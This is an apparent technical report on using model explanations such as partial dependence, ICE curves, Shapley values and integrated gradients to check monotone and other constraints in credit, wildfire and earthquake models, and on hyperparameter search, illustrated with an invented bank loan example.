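# Using explanations to check constrained models and to tune hyperparameters

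## Background: constraints, explanations and hyperparameter search

Explanation methods show which inputs a trained machine-learning model relies on and in which direction each input pushes the prediction. They are best known for explaining single decisions, such as a refused loan, but they have two less familiar uses. Engineers can use them to check whether a model built under a rule, for example that predicted risk must not fall as debt rises, behaves as intended. Engineers can also turn the explanations into a score and have an automatic search look for model settings that improve that score.

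The definitions use one example, a bank that wants to predict whether an applicant will default on a loan. Its model estimates the probability of default from five inputs: the applicant's debt-to-income ratio ("debt ratio"), credit score, number of late payments, age, and the code of the branch that took the application. The model consists of boosted trees, which are many small decision trees added together, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The bank also has a neural network for methods that need one. All the bank's numbers are invented.

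### How a hyperparameter search works

Training sets a model's parameters, such as the debt ratio at which a tree splits applicants into two groups. Hyperparameters are settings that someone must choose before training starts. For boosted trees, they include the number of trees, their depth, the learning rate (how large a correction each new tree makes) and the strength of a penalty that keeps the corrections small. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, a benchmark of credit-risk models, Koklev (2025) tried five values for each of four hyperparameters on most datasets, or 625 combinations.

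Nobody can calculate the best combination of hyperparameters in advance, so the search works by trial and error. It trains a model with one combination on the training set, scores it on a separate validation set, and repeats with other combinations until the budget runs out. A grid search like Koklev's tries every combination on a list. A random search picks combinations at random, and Bayesian optimisation fits a fast statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose which combination to try next. The bank then keeps the model with the best validation score and measures it once, on a test set that played no part in training or search. *Tuning for Trustworthiness* (Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein, 2025) splits its data 60/20/20 into these three sets. A search with several goals can return a Pareto front, the set of candidates that cannot improve on one goal without getting worse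 on another.

If test data leak into the hyperparameter search, the final performance estimate will be too optimistic. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) warn in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* that the leak can be indirect. For example, a bank that fills in missing credit scores with an average over all its records has already used test data in training.

Validation scores also mislead because they are noisy, and a search that takes the best of several hundred noisy scores partly selects for luck. Suppose the bank's first combination has a test error of 0.230. After ten trials, the combination with the lowest validation error has a validation error of 0.200 and a test error of 0.210. After forty trials, the search has switched to a combination with a validation error of 0.197 but a test error of 0.216. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning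 in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this 0.006 rise in test error "overtuning"; here it cancels 30% of the search's earlier 0.020 improvement. They reanalysed several large collections of past searches. Among runs in which the search had found a non-trivial improvement at some point, about 60% showed no overtuning, while about 10% ended on a combination worse than the default or the first one tried.

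In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks to measure the effect of tuning directly on the test set. Reported accuracy rose on every benchmark, but often by little compared with the variation between random data splits. When every model was tuned this way, their ranking barely changed. These results are fairly reassuring about accuracy, but the experiment did not cover explanation scores, which may well be noisier.

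### Kinds of constraint

The commonest rule in lending concerns the direction of an effect. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a manual page for a popular boosted-tree library, has the definition. An increasing constraint on one input means that

$$f(x_1,\dots,x,\dots,x_n)\;\le\; f(x_1,\dots,x',\dots,x_n)\quad\text{whenever } x\le x',$$

with every other input the same on both sides. A decreasing constraint flips the first inequality. The user enters +1, −1 or 0 for each input. The bank would enter +1 for debt ratio and late payments and −1 for credit score. Age gets 0, since its effect, as Koklev notes, is often U-shaped, and so does the branch code, whose values have no natural order.

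On five credit datasets, Koklev measured how much such constraints reduce AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The loss ranged from about zero to 2.9% and was largest on a Polish bankruptcy dataset where 41 of the 64 inputs were constrained. The software enforces a wrong direction as strictly as a correct one, so a mistaken constraint can reduce AUC much more. When Koklev deliberately reversed the signs, the average loss in XGBoost rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and the loss on one consumer-credit dataset reached 21.2%.

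Other constraints limit which inputs may interact. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, which happens in a tree when both appear on the same path from the root to a leaf. XGBoost's *Feature Interaction Constraints* describes how a user lists the groups of inputs that may share a path, and mentions regulation as a reason to forbid an interaction even when it improves the fit. The bank might let debt ratio and credit score interact with each other but not with age. A blunter constraint is to leave an input out entirely. A model that never receives the branch code cannot use it directly, although other inputs may carry some of the same information.

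Physical laws are a further kind, for which lending has no counterpart. A neural network that predicts the velocity of a fluid at many points should keep total momentum constant if nothing enters or leaves. Baez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, compared two ways of imposing laws like this one. The first adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

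$$\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|c(t)-\hat c(t)\right|^2,$$

where $c(t)$ is the correct total at time $t$, $\hat c(t)$ is the total that the network predicts, and $\lambda$ is a hyperparameter. Training trades violations of the law against other errors, so some violation survives. The alternative is a correction built into the output. It works out how far the total is off and spreads the difference evenly over all the points, which makes the total come out right whatever the network did. On the wave equation the average error in the total was 2.10 with neither device, 0.40 with the penalty and about 0.00001 with the correction. On all five equations in the experiment the correction beat the penalty by a factor of more than 400.

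Monotone constraints involve the same choice, between what Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) call "soft" and "hard" monotonicity in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*. The soft kind usually penalises a wrong-way slope at the data points and guarantees nothing elsewhere. If no past applicant had a debt ratio above 60%, the penalty doesn't stop predicted risk from falling between 60% and 90%. The hard kind rules this out by design. The simplest way to do so in a neural network is to allow no negative weights and use only activation functions that never decrease, because a chain of non-decreasing steps is itself non-decreasing. But with ReLU, the common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, such a network can represent only convex functions, so predicted risk could never level off at high debt. Sartor and colleagues proved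 that other arrangements of weights and activations avoid this limit and keep the guarantee.

If the bank trains a ReLU network freely, verifying afterwards that it is monotone is very hard in the worst case. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies the problem of deciding whether a network is monotone over all inputs as co-NP-complete. One pair of applicants is enough to prove a violation, but no known algorithm can quickly rule out violations for every network, and none exists unless P = NP. Particular networks may still be easy to verify. The result makes it attractive to build the rule into the network. A bank that has used only a penalty can turn to explanations for evidence that is easier to obtain.

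### Four explanation methods

Partial dependence shows how the average prediction changes with one input. The bank takes its $n$ past applicants, overwrites every debt ratio with the same value $v$, leaves the other inputs $x_{\text{rest}}$ alone, and averages the predictions:

$$PD(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(v,\;x^{(i)}_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

Repeating this for many values of $v$ gives a curve. One applicant's curve, before any averaging, is called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Koklev drew both averaged and ICE curves for repayment delay in Taiwanese credit-card data. The unconstrained model's curves had dips where a longer delay lowered the predicted risk, and the constraint suppressed them.

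Shapley values belong to the attribution methods, which give each input a number for its contribution to a prediction. They come from game theory, as a way to divide a payout among players who earned it together. Write $N$ for the set of all inputs and $f(S)$ for the prediction when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big].$$

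The bracket is the change in the prediction when input $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. The simplest way to treat an input as "unknown" is to replace its value with that of a reference applicant. *HyperSHAP*, by Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, describes this as baseline imputation.

Suppose an applicant has a debt ratio of 45% and a credit score of 620, and a reference applicant has 20% and 700. Their other inputs are identical, so only four predictions matter, one for each combination of debt ratio and credit score.

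| Debt ratio | Credit score | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (reference) | 700 (reference) | 10% |
| 45% | 700 (reference) | 16% |
| 20% (reference) | 620 | 20% |
| 45% | 620 | 34% |

If debt ratio enters first, it adds 16 − 10 = 6 points. If it enters after credit score, it adds 34 − 20 = 14. The two orders have equal weight, so its Shapley value is the average, 10 points. Credit score adds 10 points when it enters first and 18 when it enters second, an average of 14. The two values sum to 24 points, the gap between the applicant and the reference. The calculation needs 32 predictions for five inputs and more than a billion for thirty, so SHAP tools often approximate the values. KernelSHAP, for instance, samples some subsets of the inputs and fits a weighted regression to them.

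Integrated gradients is an attribution method for models with usable slopes, such as neural networks. (A tree model's output is a staircase, flat almost everywhere.) It moves in a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and accumulates the slope along the way:

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Suppose the bank's neural network predicts $0.10+0.06u+0.10v+0.08uv^2$, where $u$ and $v$ run from 0 to 1 as debt ratio and credit score move from the reference to the applicant. This formula reproduces all four rows of the table, so the Shapley values are still 10 points for debt ratio and 14 for credit score. Integrated gradients gives 8.7 and 15.3. Both pairs sum to 24, and both are correct for the same model and reference. They differ because the Shapley calculation uses only the predictions at the four corners,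 while integrated gradients uses only the gradients along the straight line from the reference to the applicant.

Permutation importance is cruder. The bank shuffles one column, say the branch codes, among its applicants and measures how much worse the model predicts. If AUC drops from 0.80 to 0.74, the importance of the branch code is 0.06. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein class this as a global method because it describes the model over a whole dataset, whereas Shapley values and integrated gradients are local methods, which explain one prediction at a time. Permutation importance can show that a model uses a feature but not the direction of its effect, such as whether predicted risk rises with debt.

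### What makes an explanation good

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations and sorts the measures by the quality they target. One quality, plausibility, is how well an explanation matches what people expect. It is easy to confuse with fidelity, which is how well the explanation matches what the model actually uses. Stability, as used here, combines two more of these qualities: similar cases should get similar explanations, and repeated runs should give the same result.

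Agreement is how similarly different methods rank the inputs of one model. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein measure it with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs and $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of input $j$. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. With more than two methods, they average over all pairs.

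These qualities can come apart. Say that one branch happened to handle most of the bank's troubled loans during the training period, and the model now relies on the branch code above everything else. The bank has three rankings of the inputs:

| Rank | Form letter | Shapley values | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt ratio | Branch code | Branch code |
| 2 | Credit score | Debt ratio | Credit score |
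| 3 | Late payments | Credit score | Debt ratio |
| 4 | Age | Late payments | Late payments |
| 5 | Branch code | Age | Age |

The bank sends the form letter to every applicant, whatever the model did. The letter is the most plausible of the three explanations and perfectly stable, but it has no fidelity. The Shapley ranking is faithful but will look wrong to any loan officer. Its agreement with permutation importance is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and its agreement with the form letter is 1 − 120/120 = 0. The two real methods therefore agree closely, but the bank should not use the model they explain. Agreement also doesn't establish fidelity, since two copies of the form letter would agree perfectly.

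Dembinsky and colleagues also point out that people who see an unexpected explanation cannot be sure whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. For example, a loan officer who sees "branch code" ranked as the most important feature might reasonably blame either.

### Neighbouring work that shares the vocabulary

Using explanations to check a model assumes that the explanation method works, which a separate line of research tests. The best-known example is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Saliency maps are image attributions that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a properly trained one. Plain gradients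 and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed nearly the same when the weights became random. Those maps still looked convincing, but so does the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data and task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version.

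Another line of research explains the tuning process itself. In HyperSHAP, the players in the Shapley formula are hyperparameters instead of applicants' attributes. One of its calculations starts from a default configuration, switches some hyperparameters to their tuned values, and uses the resulting validation performance as $f(S)$. The arithmetic is the same as in the loan table, but the result would show how much tree depth contributed to the gain in accuracy, not how the model treats debt. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) lists more tools of this type for Bayesian optimisation, some of them built on Shapley values or partial dependence. *o-MEGA* (2025) is closer to the subject of this report, but it tunes the explanation rather than the model, searching over explanation methods and their settings for the combination with the best fidelity and plausibility.

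In checking, the bank already has a trained model and a rule, and it compares the model's explanations with the rule. In tuning, the bank has not yet chosen a model, so the search trains many candidates, computes an explanation score for each, and favours the ones that do well on both that score and accuracy. An explanation score can be any single number computed from explanations, or from the model's structure as a stand-in for them. A person reviews a strange explanation found during checking, whereas one found during tuning only lowers the candidate's score before the search moves on to the next candidate.

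## Checking a constrained model against its explanations

The bank first lists how it expects the model to respond to each input. It then draws curves that show how the model actually responds, compares them with the list, and looks for the cause of each mismatch. The list has to come first because almost any curve looks reasonable after the fact. A loan officer who sees predicted risk fall at high debt ratios can easily attribute the fall to wealthy people with large mortgages. If the bank has already written that risk should rise with debt, the fall counts as a mismatch and somebody has to investigate it.

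### The procedure

An expectation names an input, the direction in which it should move the prediction, the range over which this should hold, and the inputs it may interact with. The bank's list might look like this:

| Input | Predicted risk should | Range | May interact with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | Rise | 0–60% | Credit score |
| Credit score | Fall | 450–800 | Debt ratio |
| Late payments | Rise | 0–8 | Nothing |
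| Age | (no rule) | 21–75 | Nothing |
| Branch code | Hardly change | All branches | Nothing |

To choose the direction of each constraint, the bank can use Koklev's protocol. Koklev took each direction from economic reasoning and earlier credit research, compared it with the training data only, and left an input unconstrained when the evidence was mixed. This led to constraints on 3 of 8 inputs in data from the lending platform Lending Club and on 9 of 23 in the Taiwanese credit-card data. The protocol also covers how each column encodes its values. If the bank stores credit scores as grades from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), risk should rise with the number in that column, even though risk falls as the credit score rises.

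The bank then draws a partial dependence curve for every input and ICE curves for a few hundred applicants. Koklev recommends drawing them for an unconstrained model, to see where the data conflict with the list, and for the constrained model, to see what the constraint changed. Partial dependence and ICE curves both overwrite one input at a time, so they can involve applicants who don't exist, such as someone with a credit score of 790 and eight late payments. A dip that appears only for such applicants is a minor finding.

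Inspecting hundreds of curves by eye is tedious, so it helps to count violations. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, moves one input a small step $h$ up and down in each case and computes

$$D(x)=f(x_j+h,\;x_{\text{rest}})-f(x_j-h,\;x_{\text{rest}}).$$

The violation rate is the share of cases in which $D$ has the wrong sign, excluding cases where the prediction moves by less than a thousandth of its range. Kriuk set $h$ to 5% of the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data. In boosted trees, a step this small may not cross any split, so the bank should repeat the count with larger steps.

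Comparing four predictions can reveal an interaction between two features. In the earlier loan example, the predictions were 10%, 16%, 20% and 34%. The higher debt ratio added 6 points at a credit score of 700 and 14 points at a score of 620, a difference of 8 points. Part of that difference arises because boosted trees for a yes-or-no outcome add up their contributions in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and convert the sum to a probability at the end. If debt ratio and credit score did not interact in log-odds, the fourth prediction would be 30%. So 4 of the 8 points come from the conversion and the other 4 from a real interaction, which the bank's list allows. For debt ratio and age, which must not interact, the same comparison in log-odds should give a difference of zero.

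A mismatch can come from the data, the code or the constraint. Suppose predicted risk dips between six and seven late payments. Perhaps only a dozen applicants had seven and most of them happened to repay, which is too little data to support the dip. Perhaps the import script turned missing values into sevens. Or perhaps the bank's collections department phones everyone after the seventh late payment and gets many of them to pay, so the dip is real and the expectation was wrong. The curve looks the same in each case, so the bank has to check its records to find the cause.

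### A credit-scoring check from 2018

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a challenge for explainable machine learning and encouraged entrants to make their models monotone in 16 inputs. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, used the challenge's data to test whether an ordinary neural network had learned the required directions. In distillation, a simple model learns to imitate a complicated one. Their simple model was a constant $h_0$ plus one curve $h_i$ per input, and training chose the curves that minimised

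$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(F\big(x^{(t)}\big)-h_0-\sum_{i=1}^{p}h_i\big(x_i^{(t)}\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $F$ is the network's output, $p$ the number of inputs and $T$ the number of cases. The user reads each curve in the same way as a partial dependence curve.

For 15 of the 16 inputs, the curve ran in the required direction. The exception was "Months Since Most Recent Trade Open", the time since a person last opened a credit account. The prediction should have fallen as this time increased, but it rose. Partial dependence, averaged SHAP values and averaged gradients all showed the same rise. Tan and colleagues then tested the network directly, in effect by computing an ICE curve for every record, and found that the prediction rose in 70% of them.

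They did not trace the cause. It may involve a related input, the number of accounts opened in the last 12 months, whose curve was as expected. Anyone whose newest account is two months old has opened at least one account in the past year, so the two inputs overlap heavily, and the network could have divided the information between them in an odd way. The expected direction may also be wrong when the other input is held fixed.

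The direct test makes the one failure convincing. The 15 passes are weaker evidence because they rest on curves that average over everybody.

### How an average hides violations

Take a model $f=x_1x_2$ that should rise with $x_1$, and suppose that $x_2$ is +1 in 75% of cases and −1 in the other 25%. The slope in $x_1$ equals $x_2$, so the average slope is

$$0.75\times(+1)+0.25\times(-1)=+0.5 .$$

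The partial dependence curve is a straight line that rises by 0.5 per unit, so the model passes the check. Yet in a quarter of cases the prediction falls by one unit whenever $x_1$ rises by one. ICE curves would show this as two bundles of lines with opposite slopes, and the violation rate would be 25%.

In an extreme case using synthetic data, Tan and colleagues added several interactions to a known formula, including the term $x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ varied evenly between −1 and 1. The curve for $x_2$ did not change, because the new term averages to zero over $x_1$. Averaging can also discard a lot of information in models trained on real data. On loan data from Lending Club, individual SHAP values, which add up to the network's output, predicted a loan's risk score with a root-mean-square error of 1.99. When Tan and colleagues averaged the SHAP values into one curve per input, the error rose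 to 5.10.

Shapley values for a single case can also miss a violation. An example is the model $f=x_1x_2$ with reference $(0,+1)$ and a case where $x_2=-1$. Moving $x_1$ from 0 to its value in the case changes the prediction by $x_1$ if $x_2$ is still at its reference value, and by $-x_1$ if $x_2$ has already moved to $-1$. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of these two changes, so it is always zero, even though the prediction for this case falls as $x_1$ rises.

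Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, found a similar failure in a small neural network that predicts credit default. One applicant had five late payments on record, one of them 30 to 59 days late, and Chen added another payment that was 30 to 59 days late. The predicted probability of default fell by 0.015 when it should have risen, but the Shapley value of that input went up. Chen used a reference of zero for every input, including monthly income. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) cautions that zero is not always a sensible choice.

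### A wildfire model and textbook physics

Scientists run the same kind of check on models of physical systems. Kriuk trained boosted trees on 26,681 Eurasian fires to predict severity on a three-level scale from controlled burn to wildfire. The inputs were temperature, humidity, wind, precipitation and the fire's coordinates. According to the textbook, severity should rise with temperature and wind and fall with humidity and precipitation. The model had no constraints, so it could learn different relationships.

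Kriuk split the data in three ways, trained five models for each split, and recorded the sign of each weather input's average effect. Of the 60 signs, 53 matched textbook physics. Temperature and humidity matched in all 15 models, wind in 14, and precipitation in only 9. The violation rate was about 0.48, so in individual cases the prediction moved the wrong way almost as often as the right way, even though the average signs suggest that the model had learned most of the physics. The average effects were also weak, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero for only 13 of the 60.

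The coordinates explain much of this. Location predicts much of the usual climate and land use, so a model that has the coordinates can do fairly well without the weather inputs. When an input barely affects the predictions, the sign of its effect is close to arbitrary. The mismatch for precipitation seems to have come from the labels. When Kriuk split the most severe class into forest fires and natural fires, the average effect of precipitation became about 40 times larger and had the textbook sign in all 15 models.

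Other researchers check less or take different precautions. Pierzyna, Basu and Saathof (2025), in *OTCliM*, modelled the atmospheric turbulence that blurs telescope images at 17 sites in New York State, and they report that they used SHAP to confirm the models' physical consistency. Their importance measure averages the absolute values of the SHAP contributions, so it can show that a model relies on sensible inputs but not whether each input raises or lowers the prediction. Ismaili, Jnglin Wills and Beucler (2026), in *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes*, trained a network to predict how weather systems over the Gulf Stream carry heat, moisture and momentum up and down. They left out sea surface temperature and land fraction so that the network could not use them as stand-ins for location, a precaution that Kriuk's result suggests was wise.

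### False alarms from attributions

Some checks plot SHAP values instead of predictions. Each dot is one case, with the input's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis, and the user looks for a stretch where the SHAP values move in the wrong direction. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) mainly uses formal proofs to find violations, but it includes such a plot for an unconstrained model of sideways ground movement in earthquakes. The SHAP values for ground acceleration drop sharply between 0.42 and 0.52 g, where they should rise. The model may well break the rule there, but a drop in this kind of plot doesn't prove it.

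The formula $f=x_1x_2$ shows why. It rises with both inputs when they are positive. With $(0,0)$ as the reference, $x_1$ adds nothing if it enters first, because $x_2$ is still 0, and adds $x_1x_2$ if it enters second. Its Shapley value is the average, $x_1x_2/2$, which is 2 for the case $(1,4)$ and 1 for the case $(2,1)$. The dot at $x_1=2$ is therefore lower than the dot at $x_1=1$, which looks like a violation even though the model is monotone. The Shapley value fell because $x_2$ dropped from 4 to 1.

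If $x_1$ rises from 1 to 2 while $x_2$ stays at 4, the Shapley value goes up from 2 to 4. In a monotone model it can never fall when only that input rises, provided that the calculation replaces absent inputs with values from background data. To see this, take one background case $b$. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S} w_S\,\big[f(x_i,\,x_S,\,b_{\text{rest}})-f(b_i,\,x_S,\,b_{\text{rest}})\big],$$

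where $S$ runs over all sets of other inputs and the weights $w_S$ are the positive fractions in the Shapley formula. Now raise $x_i$ to $x_i'$ and change nothing else. The second term in each bracket does not contain $x_i$, so it cancels when one subtracts the old Shapley value from the new one:

$$\phi_i(x')-\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S} w_S\,\big[f(x_i',\,x_S,\,b_{\text{rest}})-f(x_i,\,x_S,\,b_{\text{rest}})\big]\;\ge\;0 .$$

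Each bracket now compares two predictions that differ only in input $i$, and in a monotone model the one with the higher value of $i$ cannot be lower. SHAP tools average the result over many background cases, and an average of non-negative numbers is also non-negative. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this property "demand monotonicity", and Chen proves it for a single reference.

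So if only one input rises and its exact Shapley value falls, the model has broken the rule. A small fall in a sampled estimate, such as one from KernelSHAP, may be noise. A model can also break the rule without the Shapley value falling, as in Chen's applicant example, because the value can rise while the prediction falls. An ICE curve checks the direction more directly, since it shows how the prediction changes when one input moves and the others stay fixed. Shapley values are more useful for seeing how much each input contributes.

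Integrated gradients lack this guarantee. Chen's counterexample is $f=x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$ with reference $(0,0)$. Going from $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$ raises the prediction from 0.50 to 0.75 but lowers the attribution of $x_1$ from 0.25 to 0.19. This happens because moving the case changes the whole line along which the method accumulates slopes.

Chen does recommend integrated gradients for another kind of rule. A lender may require that a payment 90 days late always counts for more than one 60 days late. If a model obeys this rule, integrated gradients attribute at least as much to each 90-day late payment as to each 60-day one, whereas Shapley values can reverse the order. In Chen's network, integrated gradients attributed less to each 90-day late payment, so the network had broken the rule.

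Another version of the Shapley value can wrongly suggest that a model uses an input it ignores. When some inputs are unknown, this version averages the predictions over past cases that share the values of the known inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model $f=y^2$ that ignores its other input, $x$. In their data, $x=5$ occurs only in a rare case where $y$ is also 5, so knowing that $x=5$ reveals the value of $y$. The prediction for that case is 25, and the average prediction is about 2.5. The method divides the difference equally between the two inputs, so $x$ receives 11.25. In a linear model of diabetes that used only 3 of its 10 inputs, the other 7 also received non-zero values. A bank that wants to confirm that its model ignores age should therefore find out which version its SHAP tool computes.

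### When the constraint holds by construction

A network trained with only a penalty can fail the sign check, but boosted trees with a built-in monotone constraint pass it automatically. None of Kriuk's constrained wildfire models violated its own constraints, and Kriuk treats this as a test of the code rather than a result. The bank's model would pass even if the bank had set up the constraint badly, so the bank has to look for other signs of trouble.

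A constraint may have the wrong direction, such as −1 on debt ratio, and accuracy may not reveal it. When Koklev reversed the signs on the German Credit data, AUC fell by 2.5%, but the test set had only 300 applicants and the confidence interval included zero. If risk rises with debt and the constraint forbids this, the trees often do best by ignoring debt, so the curve may be flat instead of sloping the wrong way. The bank can catch the mistake by comparing the curve with its written list. It should also compare the curve with that of an unconstrained model, in case the list is wrong.

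A constraint can also end up on the wrong column. XGBoost accepts constraints as a list of numbers in column order. Suppose that a colleague reorganises the bank's data and moves age to the front:

| Position | Constraint | Intended column | Actual column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | Debt ratio | Age |
| 2 | −1 | Credit score | Debt ratio |
| 3 | +1 | Late payments | Credit score |
| 4 | 0 | Age | Late payments |
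| 5 | 0 | Branch code | Branch code |

The resulting model satisfies every constraint it was given, but predicted risk can no longer rise with debt, and late payments have no constraint. The bank could suspect the mistake from the age curve, which never falls even though nobody meant to constrain age. It can avoid the mistake by assigning constraints by column name. XGBoost's Python and R packages allow this, as does scikit-learn, another machine-learning library.

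An input can lose its effect even when its constraint is correct. A model that does not use debt ratio satisfies any monotone constraint on it, because changing the ratio never changes the prediction. XGBoost's manual describes one way this could happen. The library's faster training methods consider only a limited number of split points, and a monotone constraint may rule out all of them, so that the tree does not split. The manual suggests increasing the number of candidate split points. An input that has lost its effect has a flat curve and Shapley values close to zero.

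The bank can measure how much the constrained inputs still contribute by training another model without them. Kriuk derives a general bound from this comparison. The constraint always permits a model that ignores the constrained inputs, so the best constrained model cannot do worse than the best model without those inputs. Write $A$ for the best score without constraints, $A_c$ for the best with them, and $A_0$ for the best without the constrained inputs. Then

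$$0\;\le\;A-A_c\;\le\;A-A_0 .$$

If the performance lost to the constraint, $A-A_c$, is close to its upper limit, the constraint has removed nearly all the benefit of the inputs, and the bank should reconsider the constraint's direction. It could also include the constraint as a setting in the hyperparameter search. If the upper limit is close to zero, even a wrong constraint on these inputs will lower performance only slightly. The bound holds only approximately in real training runs. In Kriuk's experiments, some models scored up to 0.022 higher than models they should not have beaten, so smaller differences mean little.

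The hardest problem to notice is an effect that has moved to a correlated input with no constraint. Kriuk's wildfire models show how large this can be. The scores are macro-F1, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1 that gives each severity class equal weight, and they come from random splits of the data:

| Inputs | No constraints | Textbook constraints on weather |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and coordinates | 0.83 | 0.78 |
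| Weather only | 0.74 | 0.38 |

The textbook constraints seem to reduce performance only slightly when coordinates are among the inputs. Without coordinates, the constrained model does only slightly better than always guessing the most common class, which scores 0.31. The constrained model with coordinates therefore satisfied every weather constraint but got most of its skill from location. The drop without coordinates may be unusually large here because the difference between a controlled burn and a wildfire partly reflects human decisions, which the textbook constraints do not cover.

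In the bank's model, the branch code could act as the coordinates did. It would be a warning sign if its Shapley values grew and those of debt ratio shrank when the bank switched on the constraint. This is only a hint, because SHAP divides credit between correlated inputs (*Data-Efficient Indentation Size Effect Mitigation in Steels Using Machine Learning*, 2026), and the division can shift for other reasons. For a firmer answer, the bank can keep the constraint and retrain without the branch code. If AUC then drops sharply, the model depended on the branch code for much of its accuracy.

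Preprocessing can also undo a constraint. Suppose the bank adds an unconstrained column for the income left after debt payments, which its software computes from the debt ratio. The constraint guarantees that predicted risk does not fall when the debt ratio rises and every other column stays the same. But when a real applicant's debt ratio rises, the income column changes too, and the combined effect can lower the predicted risk. To catch this, the bank has to change the debt ratio on the original application and run it through the whole pipeline. Kriuk ran this kind of test because one of the unconstrained inputs depended partly on the weather inputs, and found no violations. A bank with dozens of derived columns has more reason to run it.

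## What a passed explanation check shows

If the bank's model passes these checks, the bank knows that the curves it drew run in the expected directions. It knows much less about the curves it did not draw, because a few hundred applicants cover only a tiny part of the possible combinations of debt ratio, credit score and other inputs. For some models, a program called a solver can check a rule for every possible input at once.

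### Four rules about moving ground

In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Krishna Kumar applied a solver to models of lateral spreading, in which an earthquake liquefies wet soil and the ground slides sideways towards a river bank or another "free face". The models learned from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, 42% of which had moved. Their four inputs are the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest free face, the slope, and the peak ground acceleration, which measures how hard the ground shook. Kumar wrote four rules:

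| Rule | When | The model must |
|---|---|---|
| Deep water | Groundwater is deeper than 5 m | Predict no spreading |
| Shaking | Acceleration rises and nothing else changes | Not lower the risk |
| Distance | The free face is over 2.5 km away and acceleration is below 0.35 g | Predict no spreading |
| Flat ground | As for distance, and the slope is below 0.1% | Predict no spreading |

Only the shaking rule is a monotone constraint. A monotone constraint can force predicted risk to fall as the water gets deeper, but it can't force the risk below 50% by a depth of 5 m. Kumar tested boosted trees (XGBoost) and explainable boosting machines (EBMs). An EBM adds up one curve per input and a few terms for pairs of inputs.

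| Model | Accuracy | Deep water | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no constraints | 82.5% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| XGBoost, three inputs constrained | 69.3% | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken |
| EBM, no constraints | 80.1% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| EBM, acceleration constrained | 70.5% | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken |
| EBM, all inputs constrained | 67.2% | Broken | Proved | Proved | Proved |

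The last model came close to satisfying all the rules. Its counterexample to the deep-water rule is a site with groundwater at 5.003 m and a predicted risk of 50.3%.

Kumar also trained 33 models with different hyperparameters and drew 120 curves for each, this time checking only the shaking rule. The 16 unconstrained models were 74–84% accurate, but almost none of their curves obeyed the rule. The 17 constrained models obeyed it on every curve but were 67–71% accurate. Always guessing "no spreading" would be right about 58% of the time, so the constraints removed a large part of the models' advantage over that guess.

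Kumar traces the violations to regions with few sites, but this can't be the full explanation. A fault confined to such regions should affect few test sites, yet constraining acceleration alone lowered the EBM's performance by 9.6 percentage points. All the data come from one earthquake, so acceleration probably varies smoothly across the city and may work as a rough map coordinate, much as location did in Kriuk's wildfire models. If so, the constraint removed a useful shortcut along with the bad physics.

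SHAP did point to a real fault here. The plotted SHAP values for acceleration drop over one range, and in that range the solver found a site where raising acceleration from 0.42 to 0.52 g lowers the predicted log-odds of spreading by 0.15.

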